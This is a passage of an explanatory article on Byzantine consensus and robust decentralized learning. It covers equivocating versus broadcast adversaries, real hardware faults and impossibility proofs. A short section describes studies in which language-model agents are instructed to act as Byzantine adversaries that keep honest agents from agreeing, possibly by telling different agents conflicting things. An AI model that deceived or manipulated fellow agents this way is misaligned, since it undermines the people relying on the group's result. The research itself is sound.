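# Consensus and distributed learning when adversaries send conflicting values to different agents

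## What is an adversary that sends conflicting values?

In distributed consensus, a group of agents, such as computers, sensors or robots, tries to agree on a common value by exchanging messages, without a central authority. In decentralized learning, a closely related problem, the agents hold machine-learning models and average the models' parameters with their neighbours. In the basic forms of both, agents accept whatever their neighbours send without checking it, so a faulty or hostile agent can spoil the result by sending false values. How much damage it can do depends on whether it must send every neighbour the same false value or can send each one a different value.

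*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the difficulty with only three agents. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. The lieutenants, both honest, tell each other what orders they received. Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and a report from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". But Lieutenant 1 would have the same two messages if the commander were honest and had ordered an attack, and Lieutenant 2 were a traitor misreporting the order. Lieutenant 1 therefore cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying, and Lieutenant 2 likewise cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 1 is.

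Since a lieutenant must obey an honest commander, and Lieutenant 1 cannot rule out that the commander is honest, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning Lieutenant 2 has to retreat. Two honest agents have each done the only defensible thing, and they have done opposite things. (Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of reasoning this informal. The rigorous version gives a general bound of at least 3f + 1 agents where f may be traitors.)

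If the commander shouts the order, both lieutenants hear the same word. He can still give a foolish order, but he can't give them conflicting ones.

### Origins

Pease, Shostak and Lamport described the problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), two years before the Byzantine generals version. They considered redundant processors that must synchronize their clocks, or agree on the reading of a sensor that each of them reads slightly differently. If none is faulty, the processors exchange values and take some kind of average. But a faulty processor can report one value to one processor and another value to the rest, so that they compute different averages.

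They wanted to achieve a condition they named interactive consistency. Every non-faulty processor must end up with the same list of values, one entry per processor, and the entry for each non-faulty processor must be that processor's true value. The entry for a faulty processor can be any value, as long as all non-faulty processors record the same one. The non-faulty processors can then apply any given averaging or filtering function to the list and all get the same answer.

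Lamport writes in his notes on the 1980 paper that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. He also says he did not invent the problem, which a group at the research institute SRI had formulated before he arrived, while working on a fault-tolerant computer called SIFT. He did name it the Byzantine generals problem, and he explains in his notes on the 1982 paper that he thought it deserved more attention and that a story would attract it. The generals were Albanian in the first version, until a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

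### Two adversaries, one difference

In current usage, a *Byzantine agent* may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by sending different values to different neighbours. An *honest agent* follows the protocol. *Equivocation* means sending conflicting messages to different recipients where the protocol calls for one message to all. A *broadcast adversary* may also send any false value, but all its neighbours receive the same one.

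In the control theory paper *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) consider agents that repeatedly update their values using a prescribed function of their own and their neighbours' values. They call an agent "Byzantine" if at some time-step it does not send the same value to all its neighbours, or if it updates with a different function. They call it "malicious" if it sends its value to all its neighbours at every step but at some step updates with a different function. Both kinds may update arbitrarily and collude. They differ only in their "capacity for duplicity", meaning whether they can send conflicting values to their neighbours.

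Every malicious agent in this sense is therefore also Byzantine, but the converse is false. A guarantee against f Byzantine agents also covers f malicious agents, but a guarantee against agents that only broadcast may fail once one of them sends conflicting values. An agent that sends everyone the same absurd number still counts as Byzantine, so an algorithm can survive a simulated "Byzantine attack" that includes no conflicting messages.

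The term "malicious" can mislead readers because most authors outside this area of control theory use it in its everyday sense. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) applies it to nodes that may send inconsistent messages to their neighbours, which LeBlanc and colleagues' malicious nodes cannot do. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of language-model agents, treats "Byzantine" and "malicious" as synonyms. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) extends "Byzantine" to agents that follow the protocol but produce unreliable answers.

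Theorists usually assume that the adversary knows a great deal. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) assumes that Byzantine agents collude and know the data, the algorithm and the models of all honest agents. *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) also lets them cut their links to neighbours at will. Few real attackers are this well informed, but theorists make the assumption because a guarantee proved against such an adversary also holds against any weaker one.

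The adversaries in He and colleagues' model cannot change an honest agent's state or tamper with a message between two honest agents. Lamport and colleagues had earlier set similar limits by assuming that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message.

### Links, timing and numbers

Whether an agent can equivocate depends partly on the network. Under *point-to-point communication*, each link is private to the two agents it connects. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) attributes equivocation to this privacy, because an agent's other neighbours don't hear what it sends to one of them. Under *local broadcast*, all of an agent's neighbours receive each of its transmissions identically, so if it sends two conflicting messages, they all receive both and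 can detect the conflict. Local broadcast is a natural assumption where agents share a channel or observe one another, as robots might observe each other's positions.

Under local broadcast, only an agent's neighbours hear it directly. An agent two links away has to rely on relays, any of which may be Byzantine. A local broadcast reaches the whole network directly only if every agent is a neighbour of every other. Khan and colleagues also define a hybrid model in which at most t of the f Byzantine agents can equivocate and the rest can only broadcast. Setting t = f gives the point-to-point case, and t = 0 gives local broadcast.

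Timing is a separate assumption. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines a *synchronous* system as one with known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one processor runs than another. An *asynchronous* system has no such limits. The paper studies cases in between, such as when limits exist but nobody knows them in advance. In a synchronous system, agents can conclude that a message that misses its deadline will never arrive, but in an asynchronous system they can't tell a dead agent from a slow one.

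Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic asynchronous protocol can guarantee exact agreement if even one agent may stop without warning. Agents in their model never lie, and each can send one message to all the others in a single step. Preventing agents from sending conflicting values would therefore not make asynchronous consensus possible, but relaxing the task might, for example by requiring termination only with probability 1. Much of the work on averaging and learning over networks assumes synchronous rounds.

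A guarantee also needs a bound on the number of adversaries. The *f-total* bound allows at most f in the whole network, while the *f-local* bound allows at most f among the neighbours of each honest agent. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025) notes that every arrangement that satisfies the f-total bound also satisfies the f-local bound. The f-local bound admits many more arrangements. For example, if every third agent in a ring of thirty is Byzantine, each honest agent has one Byzantine neighbour, so the arrangement is 1-local even though it contains ten adversaries. On a fully connected network, the two bounds are the same.

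Papers on learning often weight Byzantine agents by their influence instead of counting them. He et al. measure the share of each honest agent's incoming influence that Byzantine neighbours control, and take the largest such share. They use this measure because Byzantine agents can equivocate, sending a different message along each edge. One Byzantine agent with strong links to everybody can therefore do more damage than many with weak links, so the fraction of agents that are Byzantine is a poor measure of the threat by itself.

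### What the agents are trying to do

*Exact consensus* is the strictest task. In Khan and colleagues' version each agent starts with a 0 or a 1 and must output a 0 or a 1, subject to three conditions:

- Agreement: all honest agents output the same value.
- Validity: that value was the input of some honest agent.
- Termination: every honest agent decides in finite time.

Validity is there to exclude cheap solutions. Without it, a protocol in which everyone always outputs 0 would pass.

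*Approximate consensus* suits real-valued quantities such as temperatures or clock times. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) introduced it in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Honest agents must halt with outputs within some chosen ε of one another, and every output must lie in the range of the honest agents' starting values. Unlike exact consensus, this task has deterministic solutions in asynchronous systems too. LeBlanc and colleagues use a version without a halting time. The honest values must converge to a common limit, and they must stay inside the honest starting range at every step along the way, which is a safety condition if, say, the numbers are headings for a group of vehicles. (Their algorithm gets there by having each agent discard its neighbours' most extreme values before averaging.)

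*Gossip averaging* is the plain procedure that most of the later defences modify. Write xᵢ(t) for agent i's value in round t, and Wᵢⱼ for the weight that agent i puts on agent j's value. The weights are non-negative, those of each agent sum to 1, and Wᵢⱼ is zero unless j is i itself or a neighbour. Then

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

All values converge to the average of the starting values if everyone is honest, the network is connected, each agent keeps some weight on its own value, and each pair of neighbours uses the same weight for each other. Reaching this average is harder than reaching just some point in the honest range, and the average is what matters for learning.

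A single Byzantine neighbour breaks the procedure. Suppose agent k is Byzantine and aims to make agent i's value v after the next round. If S is the weighted sum of everything else in i's update, k sends (v − S)/Wᵢₖ, and i's new value is exactly v. With private links, k can repeat the calculation for each neighbour with a different v. A broadcast adversary sends the same number to all its neighbours in a round, so choosing that number to control one neighbour's value also fixes what the others receive.

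*Decentralized stochastic gradient descent* adds learning to gossip. The value xᵢ is now a vector holding all the parameters of agent i's model, often a very long one. The agents want parameters that minimize the average of their individual losses, where a loss measures how badly a model fits an agent's data. Each round has two steps. First, agent i estimates the gradient gᵢ of its loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) from a random batch of its own data and moves a small distance η the other way:

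yᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) − η gᵢ(xᵢ(t)).

Then it averages the results with its neighbours:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t).

A Byzantine agent skips the first step and sends arbitrary values in place of yⱼ. A defended version keeps the first step but replaces the average in the second with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of a few bad inputs.

In distributed learning, unlike in pure consensus, honest agents' models keep moving apart because each agent takes gradient steps on different data, so averaging has to repeatedly bring them back together. An honest agent with unusual data can also look a lot like an adversary.

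### Bias and disagreement

In all these tasks, an adversary can cause *bias*, where the honest agents agree on a wrong value, or *disagreement*, where they do not agree. Lamport and colleagues addressed these harms with two separate requirements: all loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. In the formal definitions above, the agreement condition rules out disagreement, and the validity condition limits bias.

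For averaging, the split is exact. Let x̄ be the average of the honest agents' values before they communicate, xᵢ⁺ the value agent i holds afterwards, and x̄⁺ the new honest average. Then, averaging over the honest agents,

mean of ‖xᵢ⁺ − x̄‖² = mean of ‖xᵢ⁺ − x̄⁺‖² + ‖x̄⁺ − x̄‖².

The left side is the total error. The first term on the right is the variance among honest agents, which measures their disagreement, and the second is the squared bias. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) build their analysis on these two quantities in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*. Honest agents communicate to reduce the variance, but this also introduces some bias, because any channel that lets in honest values also lets in false ones. They count a communication step as robust only if it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

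A small example shows how the two harms relate to the two adversaries. Suppose honest agents A and B and an adversary C are all linked, and in each round A and B each average their own value with the two they receive. Both start at 0.5. If C sends 1 to both in every round, they move together to 0.67, then 0.78, and eventually agree on C's value of 1 in the limit. If C instead keeps sending 0 to A and 1 to B, then A moves to 1/3 and B to 2/3 after one round, and they stay there. Their average is still 0.5, so the bias is zero, but they never agree. The gap between them after each round is a third of the gap between C's two messages, which C can make as wide as it likes.

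Attacks in the learning literature divide in the same way. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) tests two of them. In the "Consensus" attack, all Byzantine agents push every honest agent in one fixed direction to create bias. In the "Dissensus" attack, introduced by He and colleagues, they push each honest agent away from its honest neighbours to create disagreement. Even the Consensus attack makes some use of private links, because each false message is the recipient's own parameters plus a push, so recipients with different parameters receive different messages.

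Some definitions of success cover only one of the harms, disagreement among the honest agents. *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* defines resilient consensus as the distance between honest agents' states shrinking to zero, with no condition on where they end up. The run in which C drags A and B to 1 is a success by that definition. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, the honest language-model agents reach consensus only if they all hold the same integer at the end, and the Byzantine agents are told to keep the honest values spread apart.

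Under plain averaging on a fully connected network where every agent weights all values equally, broadcast adversaries cause bias and equivocators cause disagreement. Any number of broadcast adversaries will give every honest agent the same numbers to average, so the honest agents agree after one round. On sparser networks, broadcast adversaries can also cause disagreement. For example, four agents are connected in a line in the order C, A, B, D, where C always sends 0, D always sends 1, and the honest agents A and B again use weights of 1/3. A settles at 1/3 and B at 2/3, the same values as with the single equivocator, although neither C nor D sends conflicting values.

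## Where do conflicting messages occur in practice?

Electronic components can send conflicting values by accident, unlike the traitor in the generals story, who does it on purpose. A digital receiver reads a bit by comparing the voltage on a wire with a threshold, and no two receivers have exactly the same threshold. Suppose two receivers share a wire, and one reads anything above 1.4 volts as a 1 while the other needs 1.6 volts. A healthy transmitter's voltages are far from both thresholds, so both receivers read the same bit. But if a failing transmitter puts out 1.5 volts, the first receiver reads a 1 and the second reads a 0.

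Engineers were slow to take such faults seriously. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues wrote *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) to dispel a common belief that the problem is a myth. They thought the belief might come from the human characters in earlier papers. RVS, a research group in Bielefeld that studies computer networks and system safety, suggests that engineers were also put off by the known solutions, which needed many processors and a lot of computing time.

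### Hardware faults

The space shuttle had four general-purpose computers, which received data from remote input units over shared data buses. NASA's *Test Stories*, a wiki page that Driscoll edited in 2012, describes two occasions when these computers disagreed because of a fault elsewhere.

In the earlier case, which happened in a lab, a technician fitted the wrong terminating resistors to the end of a bus. Signals reflected off the resistors and set up a standing wave, a fixed pattern of strong and weak spots along the wire. Two computers were connected at weak spots and two at strong spots, so they split two against two, with no majority.

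The later case happened on 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124. Computer 4 began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 also disagreed with all the others, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the remaining two computers disagreed with each other too, so no two of the four agreed.

The fault was a cracked diode in one of the remote input units, and none of the computers was faulty. The crack ran across the path of the current, and as it opened it turned the diode into a capacitor, which weakened some of the bits on the bus. Whether a computer could read those bits depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varies with manufacturing, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver, so it lost bits first. Computer 2 followed as the crack widened.

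A majority vote in the first three seconds would have identified computer 4 as faulty, although it was working properly. According to NASA, four computers were enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the shuttle's software did not handle the fault correctly. Its developers already had a name for this class of fault, "non-universal I/O error".

Receivers can also disagree about whether a message arrived on time. TTP/C is a low-cost data bus developed for cars with electronic steering and braking, and some aircraft systems use it too. Each chip transmits in its own time slot, and a membership service keeps the chips in agreement about which of them are working. In the FIT project, researchers bombarded a first-generation TTP/C chip with heavy ions, which flipped random bits in its registers and memory. Over many thousands of runs, they recorded several system failures due to Byzantine faults.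 Most often, the damaged chip transmitted slightly too early or too late. Chips with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message, while chips with slower clocks rejected it.

The bus's clock synchronization algorithm could have tolerated this error on its own, but it depended on the membership service. That service stopped chips from communicating if they had classified the message differently, which split the network into two cliques. Chips in the smaller clique are supposed to shut down before their next transmission, which solves the problem if the fault is brief. In several runs, though, the damaged chip kept transmitting and dividing the remaining chips until the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip have parity checks and other protections against flipped bits. The experiment shows how such a failure unfolds, but not how often one would happen on the road, because the researchers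 induced the faults with radiation.

Conflicting values can arise even when every component works. NASA describes how this could happen with mid-value selectors, which take three redundant signals and output the middle one. Many designs also block any signal that is more than some distance ε from the selector's last output, and put a neutral value such as 0 in its place. To take illustrative numbers, let ε be 1, and let three healthy sensors give 5.95, about 5, and 4.05. The middle signal fluctuates a little, and two identical selectors sample it at slightly different moments:

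- Selector P catches the middle signal at 5.1. The lowest signal is now 1.05 away, so P blocks it.
- Selector Q catches the middle signal at 4.9. The highest signal is now 1.05 away, so Q blocks that one.

When the middle signal returns to 5, P chooses among 5.95, 5 and 0, and outputs 5. Q chooses among 0, 5 and 4.05, and outputs 4.05. Q does not recover by itself, because the highest signal is 1.9 away from Q's last output and stays blocked. The designers added blocking so that the selector could keep working after a second sensor failure, but here it makes healthy parts disagree.

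Other reported cases involve airliners. RVS summarizes a 2003 paper by Driscoll, Hall and two co-authors about a series of incidents in the digital control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner, which almost led to the whole type being grounded. Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, discusses an aircraft whose thrust reverser stayed deployed on one engine while the crew aborted a landing. The aircraft veered left and took off again just before it reached the edge of the runway. According to Daniels, this "appears to be" a variant of the Byzantine generals problem, and a Byzantine agreement protocol would have let the two engines agree on whether to stow and lock the reversers. This is his own interpretation of an Airbus incident report, so it is weaker evidence than the shuttle case, where engineers found the cracked part.

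Much of this record comes from Driscoll and his co-authors. It consists of individual cases, with no estimate of how common they are. Daniels calls Byzantine failures rare events that "seem to keep happening".

### Which settings let an adversary equivocate?

The shuttle and TTP/C buses both carry each transmission to every receiver, yet the receivers still ended up with different data. A shared wire therefore doesn't guarantee local broadcast, which is an assumption about what the receivers record. Unlike a cracked diode, a deliberate adversary may be able to choose which neighbour gets which value, and it does more damage if it can. Its ability to do so depends mostly on the communication medium.

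| Setting | Can an adversary choose a different value for each neighbour? |
|---|---|
| Private wires, or encrypted links between pairs of agents | Yes |
| Radio that all neighbours overhear | Only with difficulty, for example by aiming an antenna |
| Robots that observe one another's positions | Not for the position itself, but yes for anything sent in a private message |
| Server that forwards each posted message to everyone | Not if the server is honest |
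| Server that passes on privately addressed messages | Yes |

Encryption can make equivocation harder to notice because it keeps the sender's other neighbours from reading a message, when they might otherwise have seen that it conflicts with their own.

A robot can't be in two places at once, so it can't show different positions to different neighbours. Observers may still record different positions if their sensors have different errors or if they look at slightly different times, as the two selectors did. These differences are usually small, and the observed robot has little control over them. It fully controls what it reports about things its neighbours can't observe, such as its battery level or where it plans to go next, and it can tell each neighbour something different if it sends these reports privately.

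A server prevents clients from equivocating if it takes one upload from each client and forwards identical copies to everyone, even though each client has a private link to the server. The agents then have to trust the server, which could alter the copies itself. If clients can address messages to each other individually through the server, they can equivocate as they could over private links.

The same distinction applies to language-model agents, whose messages pass through software that the experimenter writes. A dishonest agent is a broadcast adversary if all agents post to a shared transcript, whatever its instructions, but it can equivocate if agents can message each other privately. Private messages would help the Byzantine agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, which try to stop the honest agents from agreeing. An attacker could argue for a low number to one agent and a high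 number to another, whereas on a shared transcript it would have to move them toward different numbers with the same text. A test with a shared transcript is therefore little guide to how the same agents would handle conflicting private messages.

For sensor networks, control theorists often assume a broadcast adversary, which cannot send different values to different neighbours. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, Yuan and Ishii (2022) consider this assumption reasonable because sensors get their neighbours' values by radio broadcast. They also allow the adversary to send nothing.

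The assumption becomes less restrictive when agents relay messages. A malicious agent can then change its own value and every value it passes on, so f malicious agents can produce more than f false values. An agent two links away may receive several versions of one honest agent's value by different paths. Yuan and Ishii limit this by assuming that a malicious relay cannot falsify the list of agents a message has passed through. They argue that receivers can detect such tampering if they know which neighbour sent them each message.

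### How reliable is radio as a broadcast medium?

Radio receivers lose packets, and they don't all lose the same ones. If each of ten neighbours independently loses 5% of packets, a transmission reaches all ten only about 60% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one neighbour has to work with an old value or none.

An adversary could not easily exploit these losses by luck alone. Suppose it transmits a 0 and then a 1, hoping that neighbour A hears only the 0 and neighbour B hears only the 1. At a 5% loss rate, this works about once in 440 attempts. In about 99% of attempts, at least one neighbour hears both messages and can detect the conflict.

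With a directional antenna, the adversary needs much less luck because it can aim the 0 at A and the 1 at B. How well this works depends on how narrow the beam is and where the neighbours are. Reducing the transmission power is less useful. A weak message reaches only the nearby neighbours, but they will also receive the stronger one meant for those further away.

Noise is different again, because it gives every receiver a slightly different copy even when the sender is honest. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, study decentralized learning over noisy radio links. Their agents form a ring, and each sends its model to a fixed number of agents further along. If agent j sends the model xⱼ, agent i receives

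x̃ᵢⱼ = xⱼ + nᵢⱼ,

where nᵢⱼ is random Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every parameter. The noise is independent across links and transmissions. In the experiments σ is 0.01, so two receivers' copies of the same parameter typically differ by about 0.014. For a model with 90,000 parameters, roughly the size that the settings for the simpler of their two image tasks imply, the copies are about 4.2 apart in Euclidean distance.

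Noise can make neighbours' copies differ, so they can't treat every mismatch as proof of equivocation. They have to allow some tolerance, and an adversary with private links could hide small conflicts within it. A broadcast adversary can't do this through noise alone, since it can't choose which neighbour gets which error. In Sinha and colleagues' threat model, Byzantine agents send either a random vector or the average of the honest models with one parameter changed by a large amount, and neither attack relies on sending different values to different receivers.

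The noise also builds up, because each agent trains on noisy copies of models that other agents built from noisy copies. Near the end of training, the accumulated variance settles at about

σ² / (2qηh),

where q is the number of received models that each agent averages, η is the learning rate, and h measures how sharply the loss curves. Lowering the learning rate usually helps training settle, but here it raises the noise, since smaller steps correct old errors more slowly. With h set to 1, as in the experiments, a model retains the noise of roughly its last 1/(2η) hops. The learning rate falls to about 0.002 over 500 rounds, which makes this about 270 hops.

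In the experiments, 33 of 100 agents were Byzantine. In Basil, an earlier method, each agent keeps only the received model with the lowest loss on its own data. When the Byzantine agents sent random vectors, Basil improved at first and then got worse. It had rejected all of those vectors, and it declined similarly with no Byzantine agents present, so Sinha and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to noise. Their method screens out suspicious models and averages up to 33 of the rest. It reached 93.5 to 94.9% accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, against 29.4 to 38.1% for Basil. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging, because agents using their method also received models from 66 others, compared with 10 in Basil, and took five training steps per turn, compared with one.

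## How much harder do conflicting messages make exact agreement?

On a fully connected, synchronous network, exact consensus takes at least 3f + 1 agents if the Byzantine agents can equivocate, and at least 2f + 1 if they can only broadcast. A network of 100 agents can therefore withstand 33 traitors in one case and 49 in the other. (Both figures assume that agents don't sign their messages.)

If some pairs of agents have no link, the arrangement of the links matters too. The *vertex connectivity* of such a network is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it into separate parts. If the connectivity is k, a message between any two agents can travel along at least k paths that share no intermediate agents.

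Khan and colleagues found the exact requirements for local broadcast and compared them with the long-established requirements for point-to-point links. In the table, ⌊3f/2⌋ means 3f/2 rounded down.

| Minimum | Point-to-point | Local broadcast | Point-to-point, f = 4 | Local broadcast, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the network | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Vertex connectivity | 2f + 1 | ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 | 9 | 7 |
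| Neighbours of each agent | 2f + 1 | 2f | 9 | 8 |

A network can reach exact consensus if and only if it meets every condition in its column. Some entries follow from others. With point-to-point links, the connectivity condition already rules out an agent with only 2f neighbours, because removing those neighbours would cut it off. Under local broadcast, an agent with 2f neighbours must belong to a network of at least 2f + 1 agents.

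For large f, local broadcast reduces the number of agents required by about a third and the connectivity required by about a quarter, but it reduces the number of neighbours each agent needs by only one.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one traitor

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, gave a short, rigorous proof of what the story of the commander and his two lieutenants only suggested. Suppose a protocol exists that lets agents A, B and C reach consensus even if one of them is a traitor. Take two copies of each agent's machine, all running the protocol correctly. Machines A, B and C start with 0, and machines A′, B′ and C′ start with 1. Instead of wiring them as two triangles, join them in a ring:

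A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – back to A.

Each machine still has one neighbour of each of the other two types. C, for example, has links to a B and to an A (in this case A′), so it can run the protocol as usual. Nobody designed the protocol for six machines, so there is no guarantee that the whole ring will agree. But each pair of adjacent machines is in the same position as two honest agents in a triangle with a traitor:

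- B and C both start with 0. They receive what they would in a triangle where agent A is the traitor and acts like machine A toward B and like machine A′ toward C. Both honest agents in that triangle started with 0, so B and C must output 0.
- A′ and B′ both start with 1. They receive what they would in a triangle where agent C is the traitor and acts like machine C toward A′ and like machine C′ toward B′. A′ and B′ must therefore output 1.
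- C starts with 0 and A′ starts with 1. They receive what they would in a triangle where agent B is the traitor and acts like machine B toward C and like machine B′ toward A′. The protocol must make C and A′ agree.

But C outputs 0 and A′ outputs 1, so the protocol can't exist.

A traitor can work out what to send by simulating the four machines other than the two honest ones. *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, explicitly states the result for an adversary that can simulate n + f parties, which is four here. Roughgarden (2021), who teaches the proof as a "hexagon thought experiment", describes simulation as a generic way for a Byzantine node to send conflicting messages.

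The proof needs the traitor to equivocate in every triangle. When agent B is the traitor, it has to send C the messages of machine B and send A′ those of machine B′, which started with the opposite input. Under local broadcast, C and A′ would both receive everything agent B transmits, so the triangle would no longer match the ring and the proof would not reach a contradiction.

The same proof covers any network of up to 3f agents if we divide the agents into three groups of at most f and treat each group as one agent in the triangle. A traitor in the triangle then stands for a whole group of traitors.

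### What one more agent adds

Four agents connected by private links can tolerate one traitor by using a method from Lamport and colleagues. Each agent sends its input to the other three, who then tell each other what they received. Each of the three now has three versions of that input and records the majority value.

If the sender is honest, at most one of the three versions is false, so every honest agent records the true input. If the sender is the traitor, the other three agents are honest and pass on exactly what they received, so they have the same three versions and record the same value. After doing this for every sender, the honest agents hold identical lists and can each output the majority value, with a fixed rule for ties. For larger f, the full method adds layers of relaying, up to f + 1 rounds in total.

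Local broadcast makes exact agreement much simpler on a fully connected network. Each of 2f + 1 agents announces its input once, and the others count silence as a 1. All honest agents now have the same list, so they take the majority. At least f + 1 agents are counted for the winning value, and at least one of them is honest, so validity holds. Three agents can therefore tolerate one traitor in a single round.

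Even without equivocation, 2f agents would be too few. Suppose half of them start with 0 and the other half with 1, and all are honest. The agents with 0 can't rule out that the others are f traitors pretending to have started with 1. In that case every honest agent started with 0, so they must output 0. By the same reasoning, the agents with 1 must output 1, so the honest agents disagree. An honest majority is therefore necessary against ordinary lying, and equivocation raises the requirement by another f agents.

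### Five agents in a ring

Suppose five agents are linked in a ring and f = 1. With point-to-point communication, exact agreement requires at least four agents and a connectivity of at least 3. The ring has enough agents, but its connectivity is only 2. *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024) credits Dolev with first identifying this connectivity requirement.

The problem is that agent 1 can communicate with agents 3 and 4 only through agents 2 and 5. If those two give conflicting reports, nobody on either side can tell which one is lying. Consider three runs over private links:

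- In the all-0 run, every honest agent starts with 0 and agent 5 is the traitor. It tells agent 1 that agents 3 and 4 started with 1, while agent 2 reports truthfully. Agent 1 must output 0.
- In the all-1 run, every honest agent starts with 1 and agent 5 is again the traitor. It tells agent 4 that agent 1 started with 0, while agent 2 reports truthfully. Agents 3 and 4 must output 1.
- In the mixed run, agent 1 starts with 0, and agents 3, 4 and 5 start with 1. Agent 2 is the traitor. It tells agent 1 that agents 3 and 4 started with 0, and it tells agent 3 that agent 1 started with 1.

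In the mixed run, agent 1 gets the same reports as in the all-0 run, so it outputs 0. Agents 3 and 4 get the same reports as in the all-1 run, so they output 1. (To cover every possible protocol, including those with more complicated messages, the rigorous argument again joins two copies of the system, this time in a ring of ten.)

Under local broadcast, agent 2 can't do this. When it tells agent 1 that agent 3 started with 0, agent 3 hears the claim and knows it is false.

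Khan and colleagues show how agents can use what they overhear. Suppose agent 1 sends agent 4 a message along two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5. If the two copies match, agent 4 can trust them, since a single traitor can't be on both routes. If agent 3 is the traitor and alters its copy, they won't match, and agent 4 can't tell which is right.

However, agent 2 is agent 3's neighbour, so it hears what agent 3 transmits and can report the change to agent 1. Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 altered the message or agent 2 is making a false accusation, but one of them must be the traitor, so agent 5 must be honest. Agent 1 can now trust anything that reaches it from agent 4 through agent 5.

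The original message still hasn't got through, but the two agents now have a reliable route in the opposite direction. On networks that meet the local broadcast conditions, every pair of agents can communicate reliably in at least one direction. Under point-to-point communication, consensus on a network with two-way links requires every pair to communicate reliably in both directions.

### What a broadcast adversary can still do

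Local broadcast still has a connectivity requirement because overhearing doesn't resolve every case. Suppose f is even and only 3f/2 agents separate the rest of the network into a left side and a right side. These agents can be divided into three groups, X, Y and Z, of f/2 agents each. Any two groups together contain f agents, so the agents in both groups could all be traitors.

| Run | Traitors | Honest agents' inputs |
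|---|---|---|
| All-0 | Y and Z | All 0 |
| Mixed | X and Z | Left side 0; right side and Y 1 |
| All-1 | X and Y | All 1 |

The traitors can make each gatekeeper send the same messages to both sides in all three runs. The left side then can't tell the mixed run from the all-0 run, so it outputs 0, while the right side can't tell it from the all-1 run, so it outputs 1. The two sides disagree even though no traitor has sent conflicting messages.

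If traitors can equivocate, the same trick works with only two groups of gatekeepers, because one group can act differently toward each side. Each group can then have f members, so even 2f gatekeepers are too few.

A similar argument shows that each agent needs at least 2f neighbours. Suppose agent z has only 2f − 1, with f − 1 in group P and f in group Q. In the mixed run, z starts with 0, every other honest agent starts with 1, and the agents in P are traitors. As far as z can tell, the traitors could instead be Q, with all honest agents starting with 0, so z outputs 0. As far as the other honest agents can tell, the traitors could be z and P, with all honest agents starting with 1, so they output 1. The argument fails if z has one more neighbour, because P would then have f members, and z and P together would exceed the limit of f traitors.

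### The algorithm

Khan and colleagues' algorithm for local broadcast runs one phase for each possible set F of suspects. F can be any set of up to f agents, including the empty set, so the five-agent ring needs six phases. The algorithm works even though agents don't know which phase has the right suspects.

Each agent holds a current value, initially its input. In each phase, it first floods that value through the network. Every message carries the path it has taken so far, and each agent that forwards it adds the name of the neighbour it came from. An agent ignores a message if its path doesn't exist in the network or already includes that agent. If a neighbour sends two messages with the same path in the same phase, the agent keeps only the first.

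This last rule stops equivocation. All of a traitor's neighbours hear its transmissions in the same order, so they keep the same first message and ignore any conflicting one. In effect, a traitor can flood only one value of its own per phase. The rule would not help over private links, where a traitor could send each neighbour a different first message. It could also fail on a radio channel that loses packets, because a neighbour that missed the first message would keep the second.

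After the flooding, each agent v works out what every other agent flooded, reading each value from a single path that has no suspects as relays. It sorts the agents into those that flooded 0 and those that flooded 1. One group will keep its value, and the other will consider switching:

- If at most ⌊f/2⌋ suspects flooded 0, the agents with 1 keep their value, provided there are more than f of them. Otherwise the agents with 0 keep theirs.
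- If more than ⌊f/2⌋ suspects flooded 0, the agents with 0 keep their value, provided there are more than f of them. Otherwise the agents with 1 keep theirs.

If v is in the group that may switch, v looks for f + 1 paths from f + 1 different members of the other group. The paths must share no agents except v and must not use suspects as relays. If all f + 1 paths deliver the same value, v adopts it.

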